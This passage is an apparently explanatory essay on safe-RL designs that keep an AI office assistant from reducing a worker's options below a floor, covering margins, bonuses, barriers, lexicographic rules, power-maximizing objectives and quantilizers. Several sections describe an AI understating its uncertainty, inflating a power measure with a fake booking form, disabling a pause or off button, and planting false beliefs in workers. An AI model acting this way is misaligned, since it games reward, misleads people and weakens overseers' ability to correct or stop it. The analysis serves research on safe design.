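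The constant includes the early episodes, when the tightened problem may have no solution. This can last until the margin has shrunk to half of the gap between the limit and the safest available policy, and the proof assumes the worst about each episode before then. Zuo and colleagues found the theoretical margin too conservative to use, so in their experiments, on small random problems with 20 states and five seeds, they multiplied it by 0.00001. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero, while the two methods they compared it with kept breaking the limit. It got slightly less reward than the better of the two. The experiments therefore support a shrinking margin, but not one as large as the theorem requires. When they removed a separate part of the method that steadies training, large swings in behaviour returned, so the margin wasn't enough by itself.

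### Errors that a margin misses

Shrinking the margin to zero makes sense only if all the errors shrink with it, and the error of assuming that people never make mistakes does not. A larger margin can even reduce a person's power. The worker who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu has 2.1 bits of power with 8 items, but the assistant counts 3. To meet the normal margin, the assistant lengthens the menu to 15 items, which raises the worker's power to 2.4 bits. To meet the Cantelli margin, it lengthens the menu to 37 items, and the worker's power falls to 2.2 bits because the longer menu causes more mistakes. Both formulas wrongly assume that the errors average zero in this case, so the designer has to correct the model of the worker rather than enlarge the margin.

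### The incentive to look certain

If the margin is proportional to the uncertainty the assistant reports, the assistant earns more reward by understating it. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits but it reports 0.4. The normal margin drops from 0.82 bits to 0.66, the assistant gains 1.2 points, and the risk to the worker rises from 5% to over 9%. Under the Cantelli rule the same understatement gains 4.3 points, because that rule multiplies the reported standard deviation by a larger number. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the reported uncertainty is too low for some plans and too high for others, a search for reward will tend to select the plans where it is too low. If training adjusts the uncertainty estimates to raise task reward, it will push all of them down.

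In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) describe SOOPER, a method whose safety guarantee depends on how well the agent estimates its own uncertainty. SOOPER also starts from a safe policy. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then returns to the safe policy. If the total would reach the limit, it follows the safe policy instead. The estimate includes a penalty proportional to the uncertainty of the agent's model. The guarantee holds throughout learning with high probability, but only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the truth lies within the range it gives.

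One defence is to measure the uncertainty in a way that makes it hard for the assistant to understate. Liu and colleagues' allowance depends on how often the agent has tried each action, a count that rises only when the agent collects data. Another defence is to have an independent team compare past estimates with what workers could actually do, and set σ from the differences.

Even if the assistant reports its uncertainty honestly, the margin gives it a reason to prefer workers whose options are easy to predict, and it could make options more predictable by removing the unusual ones. Suppose one plan is estimated to leave the worker 4.5 bits, with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and another 3.9 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the normal rule, the first plan needs an estimate of at least 4.64 bits and fails, while the second needs 3.82 and passes. The rule correctly rejects the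 riskier plan, since the first has a 7% risk of a shortfall and the second less than 4%, but it also favors the plan with more predictable options.

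## The view that options above the floor must carry value

Even if a margin raises the minimum to 3.82 bits, the office assistant would still reduce the worker's control from 6 bits to 3.82 to gain a tenth of a point. A designer who thinks the lost options are worth more than that can keep the floor and add a surplus bonus to the assistant's objective for options above it. The assistant then leaves an option alone if its bonus is worth more than the room or hour the option takes up.

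### A bonus for every bit

The simplest surplus bonus pays w points for each bit above the floor. The assistant maximizes

100 − b² + w(b − 3), with b at least 3

| Weight, in points per bit | Worker's power | Attainable goals | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 3 bits | 8 | 91 |
| 8 | 4 bits | 16 | 84 |
| 10 | 5 bits | 32 | 75 |
| 12 or more | 6 bits | 64 | 64 |

A bonus weight of 5 has no effect. Just above the floor, the assistant gains 6 points of task reward per bit of power it removes and loses only 5 points of bonus per bit, so it still reduces the worker to 3 bits. The bonus changes the plan only when its weight exceeds 6, the floor's shadow price. Keeping the worker at 4 bits requires a weight of 8, because removing power at that level gains the assistant 8 points per bit.

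If the task becomes twice as valuable, the shadow price rises to 12, so a weight of 8 is too low and the worker drops back to the floor. A linear bonus can also be hard to tune. If each bit of power removed gained the task 6 points, a weight of 5.9 would leave the worker with 3 bits and a weight of 6.1 would leave all 6, with nothing in between.

A penalty for falling below the floor differs from a reward for options above it, but the size it needs also depends on the shadow price. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that a penalty for breaking a limit gives the same solutions as the limit itself once its weight is at least the Lagrange multiplier, which is the shadow price. Their theorem covers the problem an agent solves at each training step, and *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves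 a similar one. In the office example, a fine of 6 points per missing bit could replace the floor. A fine of 1,000 points per missing bit would also leave the worker at exactly 3 bits, because it gives no credit for anything above that.

Some training methods would cancel a surplus bonus. Fan and colleagues propose one that removes the part of the reward signal that pushes cost up or down, and separately moves cost to the limit. In the office, plans differ only in how many bits they leave the worker, so this method would remove the whole bonus. The worker would end up at 3 bits whatever the bonus's weight.

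### A logarithmic barrier

A logarithmic barrier rewards the first bits above the floor much more than later ones. With a barrier of strength s, the assistant maximizes

100 − b² + s ln(b − 3)

As b approaches 3, the logarithm falls without limit, so no finite task reward can make up for reducing the worker to the floor. The best plan satisfies 2b(b − 3) = s, where s is the strength of the logarithmic term. When s is 2, the plan leaves the worker 3.3 bits, or about 10 goals, and earns 89 points. When s is 8, it leaves 4 bits and earns 84 points.

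The barrier does not have to exceed a threshold strength to work. Even a strength of 0.2 leaves the worker a small surplus, for a total of 3.03 bits. The barrier also protects the worker better than a linear bonus does when the task becomes more valuable. If the task's value doubles, a barrier of strength 8 still leaves the worker 3.56 bits.

Safe reinforcement learning already uses barriers, but their purpose is to keep the agent within a limit while it learns. *CSPO* (2026) describes Interior-point Policy Optimization, which adds (1/t) × log(remaining margin below the limit) to the agent's objective. Increasing t weakens the barrier and brings the agent closer to the solution under a hard limit, but it also makes the gradients near the limit steeper. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) also notes that the solution converges to the constrained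 optimum as the barrier weakens.

Most researchers in the field consider the gap between the two solutions a defect. Milosevic and colleagues call it bias and designed their method, C3PO, to remove it with a penalty that recedes as the agent approaches the limit. When the limit protects people's options, this bias is the surplus that people keep. A designer who wanted to preserve that surplus would leave the barrier at a fixed strength.

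The logarithm is undefined at or below 3 bits, so if a burst pipe takes the worker to 2.5, the assistant can't use the formula to decide what to do. Milosevic and colleagues describe an earlier barrier method with the same gap. When the agent is over its limit, that method ignores reward and only reduces the violation until the agent is back within the limit. The office assistant would need a similar rule for recovery.

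### An allowed task loss

Designers who can't say how much reward a bit of power is worth may still know what share of the task reward they would give up to leave people more power. Suppose they allow a loss of 10%. The assistant first finds the highest reward it can earn while keeping the worker at or above the floor, which is 91 points. Then it picks, from the permitted plans that earn at least 90% of that, or 81.9 points, the one that leaves the worker the most power. This plan leaves 4.25 bits, or about 19 goals. An allowed loss of 5% would leave 3.68 bits, or about 13 goals.

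Methods of this type are called lexicographic because they rank goals in order of priority, as a dictionary ranks words by their first letter and then by their second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define them through a shrinking set of policies. Π₀ is the set of all policies, and for each goal i in turn,

Πᵢ = the policies π in Πᵢ₋₁ for which (best Jᵢ in Πᵢ₋₁) − Jᵢ(π) ≤ εᵢ

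Here Jᵢ(π) is the policy's expected score on goal i, and εᵢ is the loss allowed on that goal. In the office, Π₀ contains only the plans that meet the floor. The first goal is the task, with an allowed loss of 9.1 points, and the second is human power, with no allowed loss. If the first allowance were also zero, human power would affect the choice only between plans that tied exactly on the task, and the worker would again have 3 bits.

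Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast an allowed loss with a fixed threshold. A traveller can ask for a trip that takes at most 20% longer than the fastest possible one, or for one that takes at most 30 minutes. The first limit changes with the traffic. Similarly, an allowed loss of 10% still leaves the worker 4.25 bits if the task's value doubles, whereas a linear bonus would need a new weight.

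An allowance for each decision can permit a larger total loss than the same allowance for the whole task. Skalse and colleagues prove that an agent which may lose up to τ on each action can lose up to τ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an allowance of 1 point per action could lead to a total loss of 10 points. Tercan and Prabhu report that one method with such an allowance is proven to work only for allowances that are generally too small to express what users want.

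The assistant will also give up as much task reward as it is allowed to. It now maximizes the worker's power subject to a minimum task reward, so the task reward falls to that minimum, 81.9 points, for the same reason that the worker's power fell to the floor before. Giving up the last point gains the worker only about an eighth of a bit of power.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, discuss letting a system perform its task somewhat less well to reduce side effects, such as a self-driving car splashing pedestrians as it speeds through puddles. They warn that this approach doesn't suit safety-critical harms, because the task still comes first. In the office, the floor comes before the task, so their warning applies only to the surplus above the floor.

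A designer could instead rank human power first and the task second, which would leave the worker all 6 bits and earn 64 points. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare strict rankings with limits and penalties, using an agent that can shorten its route by crossing an unsafe area. The agent crosses part of the area under a penalty or a limit above zero, but goes around it if safety ranks strictly first. They add that strict rankings suit only goals that people would never trade against each other, which may be uncommon. For example, few offices would give up 36 points to preserve the last hundredth of a bit of a worker's power.

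Strict rankings look more reasonable for a short list of safety goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above a task reward, using weights that are each large enough to outweigh everything below them. This requires the task reward to be bounded. If the office assistant must either leave all options alone or reduce them to the floor or below, the reward can vary by only 36 points between 0 and 6 bits. A weight of 37 points per whole bit would then put power strictly first.

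Even then, the agent may never finish its task. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, found that an agent whose objective is to make its most dangerous step as safe as possible can circle forever, because further steps that are no more dangerous don't worsen its result. They solved this with a time limit.

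### Limits and prices on impact

Researchers who study the side effects of AI have faced the same choice between a rule and a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers a rule that an agent must never make its starting state unreachable. The rule would forbid making an omelette, however much somebody wanted one. A penalty subtracted from the reward can be set so that the agent will break eggs to make the omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

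If every plan has a known reward and a known impact on the world, the two approaches are

limit: choose the plan with the highest reward among those with impact ≤ R

price: choose the plan with the highest value of reward − impact / R

In both cases a larger R permits more impact. Under the second rule, each unit of impact costs 1/R.

Every plan that is best under some penalty on impact is also best under some limit on impact, namely a limit equal to the plan's own impact. Any plan with a higher reward and no more impact would also have beaten it under the penalty, so no such plan exists.

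The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the assistant can leave the worker's options alone, remove 1 bit to gain 2 points, or remove 2 bits to gain 11. Under a limit of 1 bit, it removes 1 bit. With a penalty per bit instead, that plan beats doing nothing only if the penalty is below 2 points. It beats the 2-bit plan only if the penalty is above 9, because removing the second bit gains 9 points. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so as the penalty falls, the assistant goes straight from removing nothing to removing 2 bits.

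These jumps are dangerous if the next plan is a catastrophe. A designer can start with a price so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. The process is safe if there is a wide enough buffer between the price at which the AI first chooses an acceptable plan and the price at which it might choose a catastrophic one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no impact, the first price is at least 1 + α times the second if

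(smallest catastrophic impact) / (largest reasonable impact) ≥ (1 + α) / (best reasonable reward − lowest acceptable reward)

For example, suppose that every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and that the best reasonable plan earns 0.3 more than the lowest acceptable reward. If the largest reasonable impact is 1 unit and the penalty is 0.3 per unit, the best reasonable plan loses at most 0.3, so the AI chooses a plan whose reward is at least acceptable. A catastrophe has an impact of at least 10 units and earns at most 1, so it can't be the best option until the designer cuts the penalty to 0.1 per unit, a third of its original value.

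A closer calculation gives a larger margin. If the lowest acceptable reward is 0.4, a catastrophe can earn at most 0.6 more than an acceptable plan, but it has at least 9 more units of impact. The penalty per unit of impact would have to fall to about 0.067, which is 4.5 times lower than 0.3, before the catastrophe could score as well as the acceptable plan.

The buffer depends on the reward being bounded. If a plan promised an enormous reward, that reward could outweigh any ordinary penalty for the plan's impact, whereas a limit on impact would still exclude the plan. Because the buffer is a ratio, the designer can't get a starting penalty from it and has to base one on something familiar, such as the impact of making one paperclip.

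These results apply to the office if impact is measured as the number of bits lost from the original 6. A floor of 3 bits then limits impact to 3 bits, and a penalty on impact is equivalent to a bonus for each bit kept. Every plan that some linear bonus would select is therefore a plan that some floor would also select, and a bonus can skip moderate plans here too.

The buffer carries over less well, because it relies on catastrophic losses being much larger than the losses a reasonable plan may cause. If a reasonable plan may take 2 bits from the worker, and losing slightly more than 3 counts as a catastrophe, the ratio of the two losses is only about 1.5. With a reward gap of 0.3, the criterion then guarantees no buffer. In the smooth office example, the assistant leaves the worker 4 bits at a weight of 8 and 3 bits at a weight of 6. Without a floor, any weight below 6 would leave the worker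 fewer than 3 bits, so a designer who adds a bonus should also keep the floor.

An AI penalized for impact can do no better than zero impact, but an AI rewarded for options can always increase its reward by adding more options or appearing to add them.

### The pressure to inflate the measure

The main objection to a surplus bonus is that it rewards measured power, which the assistant may be able to raise without giving the worker anything useful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimization leads to systematic exploitation of small flaws in a measure. Heitzig and Potham expect their own measures to miss some subtle aspects of power, which an AI might push into undesirable states if it fully maximized those measures.

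A floor also gives the assistant some incentive to overstate the worker's power, but the assistant can gain at most 9 points by doing so, because the honest plan already earns 91 of a possible 100. A linear bonus has no such limit. At 8 points per bit, the assistant could gain 80 points by splitting every goal into about a thousand slight variations, which would overstate the worker's power by ten bits.

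Suppose the assistant can replace most of the worker's options with a booking form that offers two rooms at 64 slightly different start times. The measure counts 128 goals, or 7 bits, but the worker has only two useful choices, or 1 bit. A plan that leaves the worker 1 bit would normally score 99 points, but running the form uses up 20, which leaves 79. With only the floor in place, the assistant rejects the form in favor of a 3-bit plan without it, which scores 91. With a bonus of 8 points for each bit above the 3-bit floor, the form scores 79 + 32 = 111, while the best plan without it scores 84 + 8 = 92. The assistant therefore chooses the form, and the bonus has reduced the worker's useful choice from 3 bits to 1.

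On the other hand, a bonus can protect the worker from unintentional errors in the assistant's estimates. Suppose the assistant overestimates the worker's power by 1.25 bits, the average selection error with 100 equally good plans. A linear bonus adds 10 points too many to the score of every version of the plan, so the highest-scoring version still leaves the worker 4 bits. The table compares the hard floor with designs that all leave 4 bits when the estimates are right. The last column shows how much the form can lower a plan's score before the assistant stops using it.

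| Design | Worker's power, correct estimates | Worker's power, overestimated by 1.25 bits | The assistant uses the form if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 3 bits | 1.75 bits | 8 points |
| Margin of 1 bit | 4 bits | 2.75 bits | 15 points |
| Allowed task loss of 7.7% | 4 bits | 3.24 bits | 15 points |
| Logarithmic barrier, strength 8 | 4 bits | 3.06 bits | 26 points |
| Linear bonus, 8 points per bit | 4 bits | 4 bits | 39 points |

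The linear bonus handles honest error best and the form worst. The allowed task loss handles both fairly well, because it limits how much task performance the assistant can give up to raise the measure. These figures depend on the example and assume that the error is the same however many options the plan leaves.

### Three ways to limit the pressure

One reply is to keep the weight small. A moderate weight is a poor compromise. At 4 points per bit, the honest plan still leaves the worker 3 bits, as it would with no bonus, but the assistant now uses the form whenever doing so loses fewer than 24 points, instead of 8. A weight of 0.1 raises that threshold only to 8.4. It also makes the assistant prefer a plan that earns 90.9 points and leaves 6 bits to one that earns 91 and leaves 3, since the extra 3 bits are worth 0.3 points. A small weight stops the assistant from taking away options for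 a negligible gain, but it can't protect them when taking them away makes a real difference to the task.

Another reply is to make the bonus level off. Suppose the first bit above the floor earns about 11.5 points, and each further bit earns half as much as the one before. The total bonus can then never exceed about 23 points, however far the assistant inflates the measure. The worker has 4 bits if the estimates are right and 3.1 if they are 1.25 bits too high, and the assistant uses the form if doing so lowers its score by less than 25 points. A sharper cutoff discourages use of the form more. If the bonus gives 8 points for the first bit of surplus and nothing after that, that threshold falls to 15 points. But an overestimate of 1.25 bits then leaves the worker with 2.75 bits, the same as under a margin of 1 bit, because the assistant has no reason to leave more once it believes it has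 reached the cutoff.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence that levelling off helps. Developers often train these models to score highly with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma2-2B this way with several versions of the score. Another AI model then compared its answers with those it gave before this training, so a 50% win rate would mean no change. After adjustment for length, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, although its scores had kept rising. The model trained on the version that Fu and colleagues recommend, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, won 70.8%.

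Another version also bounded scores, by cutting off those more than one standard deviation from the average, but that model won no comparisons. A version that rescaled scores between the lowest and highest seen so far, without any levelling off, won 67%. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training of the network that predicts future reward, and the benefit was smaller with a training method that has no such network. Their results support bounded rewards, but they don't show that a bounded bonus would stop an AI from inflating a measure of human power. Levelling off also doesn't change how plans rank by measured power, and it helps only because the task eventually outweighs the bonus.

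The most cautious reply is to use measured power only to choose among plans that are nearly equal for the task. With an allowed loss of 0.5%, the assistant can give up at most 0.46 points, however high measured power goes, and it uses the form only if doing so lowers the score by no more than about 8.5 points. It still picks the plan that earns 90.9 points and leaves 6 bits. Unintentional errors in measuring power do little harm here because, if they are independent and of similar size, the plan with the highest estimate leaves the worker at least as much power, on average, as one picked at random from the near-equal plans.

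How much this helps depends on how often the assistant can leave people more options with little loss. It cannot do so in the smooth office example, where an allowed loss of 0.5% leaves the worker only 3.07 bits. This also does not correct errors at the floor itself. With the same overestimate of 1.25 bits, the worker would have about 1.9 bits, so a designer who uses human power only to break near-ties still needs a margin.

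## The view that a floor is the wrong design

Margins and surplus bonuses repair a design in which an AI maximizes performance on a task and people's control gets in the way. A designer could instead replace that design by making human power, rather than the task, the AI's whole objective. Another option is to keep the task but have the AI pursue it less hard, so that it no longer searches for the most rewarding plan the rules permit.

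### Human power as the objective

Heitzig and Potham propose an AI that has no task of its own and chooses actions by how much power they leave people, now and later. In the office example, it would leave the worker all 6 bits and look for ways to add a seventh. It would still do useful work, because people's goals include getting work done. A manager who can get ten client meetings scheduled just by asking can attain one more goal, so the AI has a reason to carry out such requests.

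When its actions affect several people, the AI combines their individual power, I₁, I₂ and so on, into one number:

aggregate power = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

Each person's term gets smaller as their power grows but never reaches zero. An extra bit for anyone always raises the aggregate, so the AI has a reason to raise people above any minimum a designer might set. The parameter ξ, which is above zero, sets how much more weight the least powerful people get. With ξ = 1, a small gain for a worker with 3 bits counts eight times as much as the same gain for a worker with 6 bits. If a spare room would help both equally, the AI gives it to the worker with 3 bits, but if only the worker with 6 bits can use it, the AI still has a reason to offer it. Under a hard floor of 3 bits, the AI has no reason to give the room to either worker, because both already meet the minimum.

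The formula specially protects a person's last bit, the choice between two goals. Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. Their terms are ½ and ½, which add up to 1, so the aggregate is 0. If the AI takes away Ana's last choice, her term rises to 1. Ben's term is always above zero, so the sum exceeds 1 and the aggregate is negative no matter how much power the AI gives him.

Heitzig and Potham prove a general version. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gains to k other people can make up for one person's last bit, provided that

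k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The protection covers one other person when ξ = 1, three when ξ = 2 and seven when ξ = 3. In larger groups it can fail. With ξ = 1 and two colleagues who have 1 bit each, the AI can raise the aggregate by taking Ana's last choice if this brings both colleagues above 2 bits. Ruling out every such trade in an office of 100 people requires ξ to be at least 6.64. At that setting, a small gain for someone with 3 bits counts a million times as much as one for someone with 6, so the AI would almost ignore the better-off worker. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 and related the protection to minimal individual rights.

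### Power over time

The AI also has to compare different futures. If Pₜ is the aggregate power t steps from now, its objective is

long-term power = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

E is the average over possible futures, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A larger η increases the penalty for ups and downs over time, and a larger ρ increases the penalty for uncertainty.

Both penalties lower the scores of plans that a floor on the average would allow. Suppose one plan gives a worker 2 bits on busy days and 4 on quiet days, which are equally common, and another gives the worker an equal chance of 6 bits or 0 bits from now on. Both plans average 3 bits. With ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the first scores the same as a steady 2.68 bits and the second the same as a steady 0.98 bits.

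Heitzig and Potham do not have the AI always take the highest-scoring action. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to

2^(βQ)

where Q is roughly the long-term power, in bits, that the AI expects after the action. This is soft maximization, and β sets how hard the AI pushes. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches an ordinary maximizer. With two actions and β = 5, the AI picks the better one 97% of the time if the difference is 1 bit, but only 59% of the time if it is 0.1 bits. Small differences, which may be nothing but model error, therefore have little influence.

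Larger errors still matter. At β = 5, overestimating an action by half a bit multiplies the odds of choosing it by 5.7. Randomness also leads to worse choices when there are many poor actions. If there are 100 alternatives, each 1 bit worse than the best action, the AI picks the best action only 24% of the time. Heitzig and Potham describe this trade-off but leave the value of β to the designer.

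### What such an AI would probably do

Some of the predicted behavior is attractive. Suppose a person wants one of two things done, presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and loses 1% of a goal's value with every step of delay. If the AI obeys at once, each goal scores 0.89. Asking for confirmation first raises the score to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958, so the AI asks once. It would also make binding promises about its own behavior, because people who know what it will do can plan better.

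The AI's response to being switched off is less reassuring. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy cases, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. A pause button adds 1 bit because the person can choose whether to pause the AI, but the person has 10 fewer bits while the AI is paused. They calculate that the AI will leave the button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. The AI will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help.

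The figure of one in eleven seems far too high. The proof uses −y^(−ξη) as the score for y bits of power, but the objective defined earlier in the paper uses −2^(−ξηy), which penalizes a loss of 10 bits much more. With ξ = η = 1, the second formula lowers the threshold to about one in a thousand. If the AI's help were worth only 3 bits, the threshold would be about one in seven, so the AI will accept being paused less readily as it becomes more useful.

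Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave everyone with fewer options. For example, if workers book more rooms than they need because they expect their colleagues to do the same, the AI could tell each of them that the others have stopped. The AI might also gain more power than it gives people, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

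To discourage lying, they suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI believes. To discourage the AI from making people dependent on it, they suggest having it plan as if it might break down at any step. But they are not sure that all these behaviors are undesirable, since the AI would engage in them only when doing so raises human power as measured. That defense is weak if the measure is wrong, which it could be because it depends on a model of how people behave.

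The booking form from the discussion of surplus bonuses shows how much depends on the measure. The form gives the worker two useful choices but counts as 7 bits, while leaving the worker's options alone counts as 6. A task reward could at least outweigh the form's advantage, but this AI has none. With β = 5, ξ = 1 and equal scores on everything else, it would choose the form 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham sketch a version in which every possible state of the world is a goal, so nobody has to draw up a separate list of goals. But if the model treated each start time as a separate state, the AI would still favor the form.

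So far the case for this objective consists of theory and toy examples. Heitzig and Potham proved the results on confirmation, promises and buttons for very small models, and they present the manipulation of beliefs as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. They leave empirical tests and methods for estimating human power in large settings to a companion paper, and call for independent experts to try to break the approach.

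Defenders of a floor can reasonably reply that a personal floor of 1 bit would protect Ana's last choice however many colleagues stood to gain, while the aggregate protects it only in small groups. A floor also lets an employer state the assistant's purpose directly. If the rooms are needed for treating patients, an AI designed to increase human power would count that as one of many goals somebody might have. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them, which would make the AI more like an ordinary assistant. But the AI would then have to guess what people want, which their original design avoids.

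### Stopping at a good enough plan

Instead of changing the task, a designer can make the AI search less hard for the best result. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for aiming at an acceptable result rather than the best possible one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough.

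Suppose the office assistant has no floor and stops at the first plan that earns at least 75 points. Any plan that leaves the worker 5 bits or fewer qualifies. If the assistant starts from the untouched office and removes options gradually, it stops at 5 bits, or 32 goals. If it first considers a plan that leaves the worker 0 bits, it stops there. If it considers plans in random order, with every level from 0 to 6 bits equally likely, the worker ends up with 2.5 bits on average and has a 60% chance of falling below 3.

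This assistant neither seeks nor avoids low levels of control. If one plan leaves the worker 5 bits of control and another leaves 3, it takes whichever it finds first. Adding a floor of 3 bits helps a great deal, because a random search then ends between 3 and 5 bits, with an average of 4. The benefit disappears as the target rises. With a target of 90 points, the worker gets between 3 and 3.16 bits.

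A target of 95 points is worse, since no plan can both earn that much and leave 3 bits. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* reports that exploration does not settle when the target is too high. In the office, a plan that earns 95 points leaves only 2.24 bits, but an assistant that keeps trying such plans will eventually overestimate how many bits one leaves by enough to accept it, just as repeated attempts eventually get a bad plan past an independent check.

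Designers can also give a satisficer a preference for surplus. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected result within a target range and use separate safety criteria to choose how to reach it. If the office assistant needs 75 points and must then leave the worker as much power as it can, the worker gets 5 bits. This is similar to the allowed task loss, but uses a fixed target instead of a percentage. The surplus comes from the second criterion, which again rewards measured power.

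### Sampling from trusted plans

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises another problem with satisficing. Building a second AI that maximizes performance on the task may be a very effective way to get a good enough result. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed the quantilizer partly to avoid this. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as what human managers would do. It ranks these plans by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. Managers rarely build an AI to book their rooms, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either.

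Suppose managers' plans leave the worker between 4 and 6 bits, with every level equally likely. With q = 10%, the assistant picks from plans that leave 4 to 4.2 bits. The worker has about 4.1 bits, or 17 goals, and the assistant earns about 83 points. The worker keeps this much only because managers usually leave at least 4 bits, and within that range the assistant still favors the plans that leave the worker least.

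Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The harm can reach that limit when the task competes with people's options. Suppose 5% of managers' plans are careless and leave the worker only 2 bits, but they free the most rooms, so they all rank in the top 10%. An assistant that picks at random from that top 10% chooses a careless plan half the time, ten times as often as a manager would. To keep the risk at 5%, the designer would need managers whose plans leave the worker below the floor at most once in 200 cases.

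Repetition makes this worse. If a harm requires two careless decisions in a row, managers cause it once in 400 cases, but an assistant that quantilizes each decision separately causes it once in four. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Quantilizing limits selection error. If a million equally good plans all appear to leave the worker 3 bits, and the errors in those estimates are independent, a maximizer leaves the worker about 0.6 bits. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth leaves about 2.1 bits. That is still below the floor, but the figure barely changes as the number of plans grows, so a designer can choose a margin without knowing how many plans the assistant will consider.

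### How much to weaken the search

Every weaker optimizer has a setting, such as β, q or the target, and recent research gives designers only limited help in choosing it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), examines systems that generate several answers and select one by an imperfect score. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, the true quality of the selected answers either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction once. Often it rises and then falls, so there is one best setting.

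Their algorithm finds that setting from examples for which both the imperfect score and the true quality are known. One of the methods they tune chooses answers by the same kind of rule as Heitzig and Potham's soft maximization. In their experiments, tuning reduced the harm from over-optimization. To apply this to human power, a designer would first need true measurements of that power, which is also the obstacle to sizing a margin by trial.

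Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an AI that scores outcomes by a fixed and imperfect objective. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes this objective causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. If those conditions hold in practice, the warning applies whether the objective is based on human power or on a task. They also prove that, however little information the designers supply, some combination of objective and search limit does better than acting without any knowledge of the world. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that a good limit exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. They add that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce.

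Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of what people really want. They recommend stopping the optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. The forum post *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* describes one possible world where q has to stay above some value to avoid disaster and another where it has to stay below a lower value, so no single setting is safe in both. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers had not tested most methods of limiting optimization in the most advanced AI systems.

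A defender of the floor can reply that these limits control the wrong quantity. Setting q to 10% limits how far the assistant departs from managers' habits, but the worker needs a limit on lost options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) supports this reply, noting that the guarantees from such limits depend on the quantity they control and that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable reward signal.

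The reply is a reason to keep a floor, but a floor doesn't require a maximizer. Suppose the assistant first discards any of the managers' plans that it estimates would leave the worker less than 3 bits, then picks from the top tenth of the rest. If the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, a careless plan that leaves 2 bits has about a 2% chance of getting past the floor. The risk that the assistant picks such a plan falls from 50% to about 1%, and otherwise the worker keeps about 4.1 bits.

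## Whether trained agents settle at their limits

The boundary theorem describes the best permitted policy, and the office assistant has so far always found it. Real agents learn by trial and error, so they may finish training above or below the floor. Most of the evidence comes from safe reinforcement learning, where simulated robots must keep their total contact with hazards, or some other unwanted outcome, within a limit during each run.

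### How training finds a limit

Many methods turn the limit into a price, using the same two alternating steps as SAC-Lag. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, write these steps as formulas. The agent adjusts its policy to increase

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and the other symbols are as before. Then the multiplier changes by α times the excess cost, without going below zero:

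λ ← λ + α(J_c − d)

As the multiplier rises, the agent eventually does better by reducing cost, and as it falls, the agent may do better by incurring more. The multiplier stops changing only if cost equals the limit, or if the multiplier has reached zero and the agent is still within the limit. Training therefore uses up any room below the limit that would improve performance on the task.

It also tends to overshoot, because the policy and the multiplier both take time to adjust. Suppose the office assistant starts training with the worker at 6 bits and the multiplier λ at zero. In each round, the assistant changes the worker's power b by 0.1 × (λ − 2b), a small step towards a higher score, and then the multiplier changes by 3 − b.

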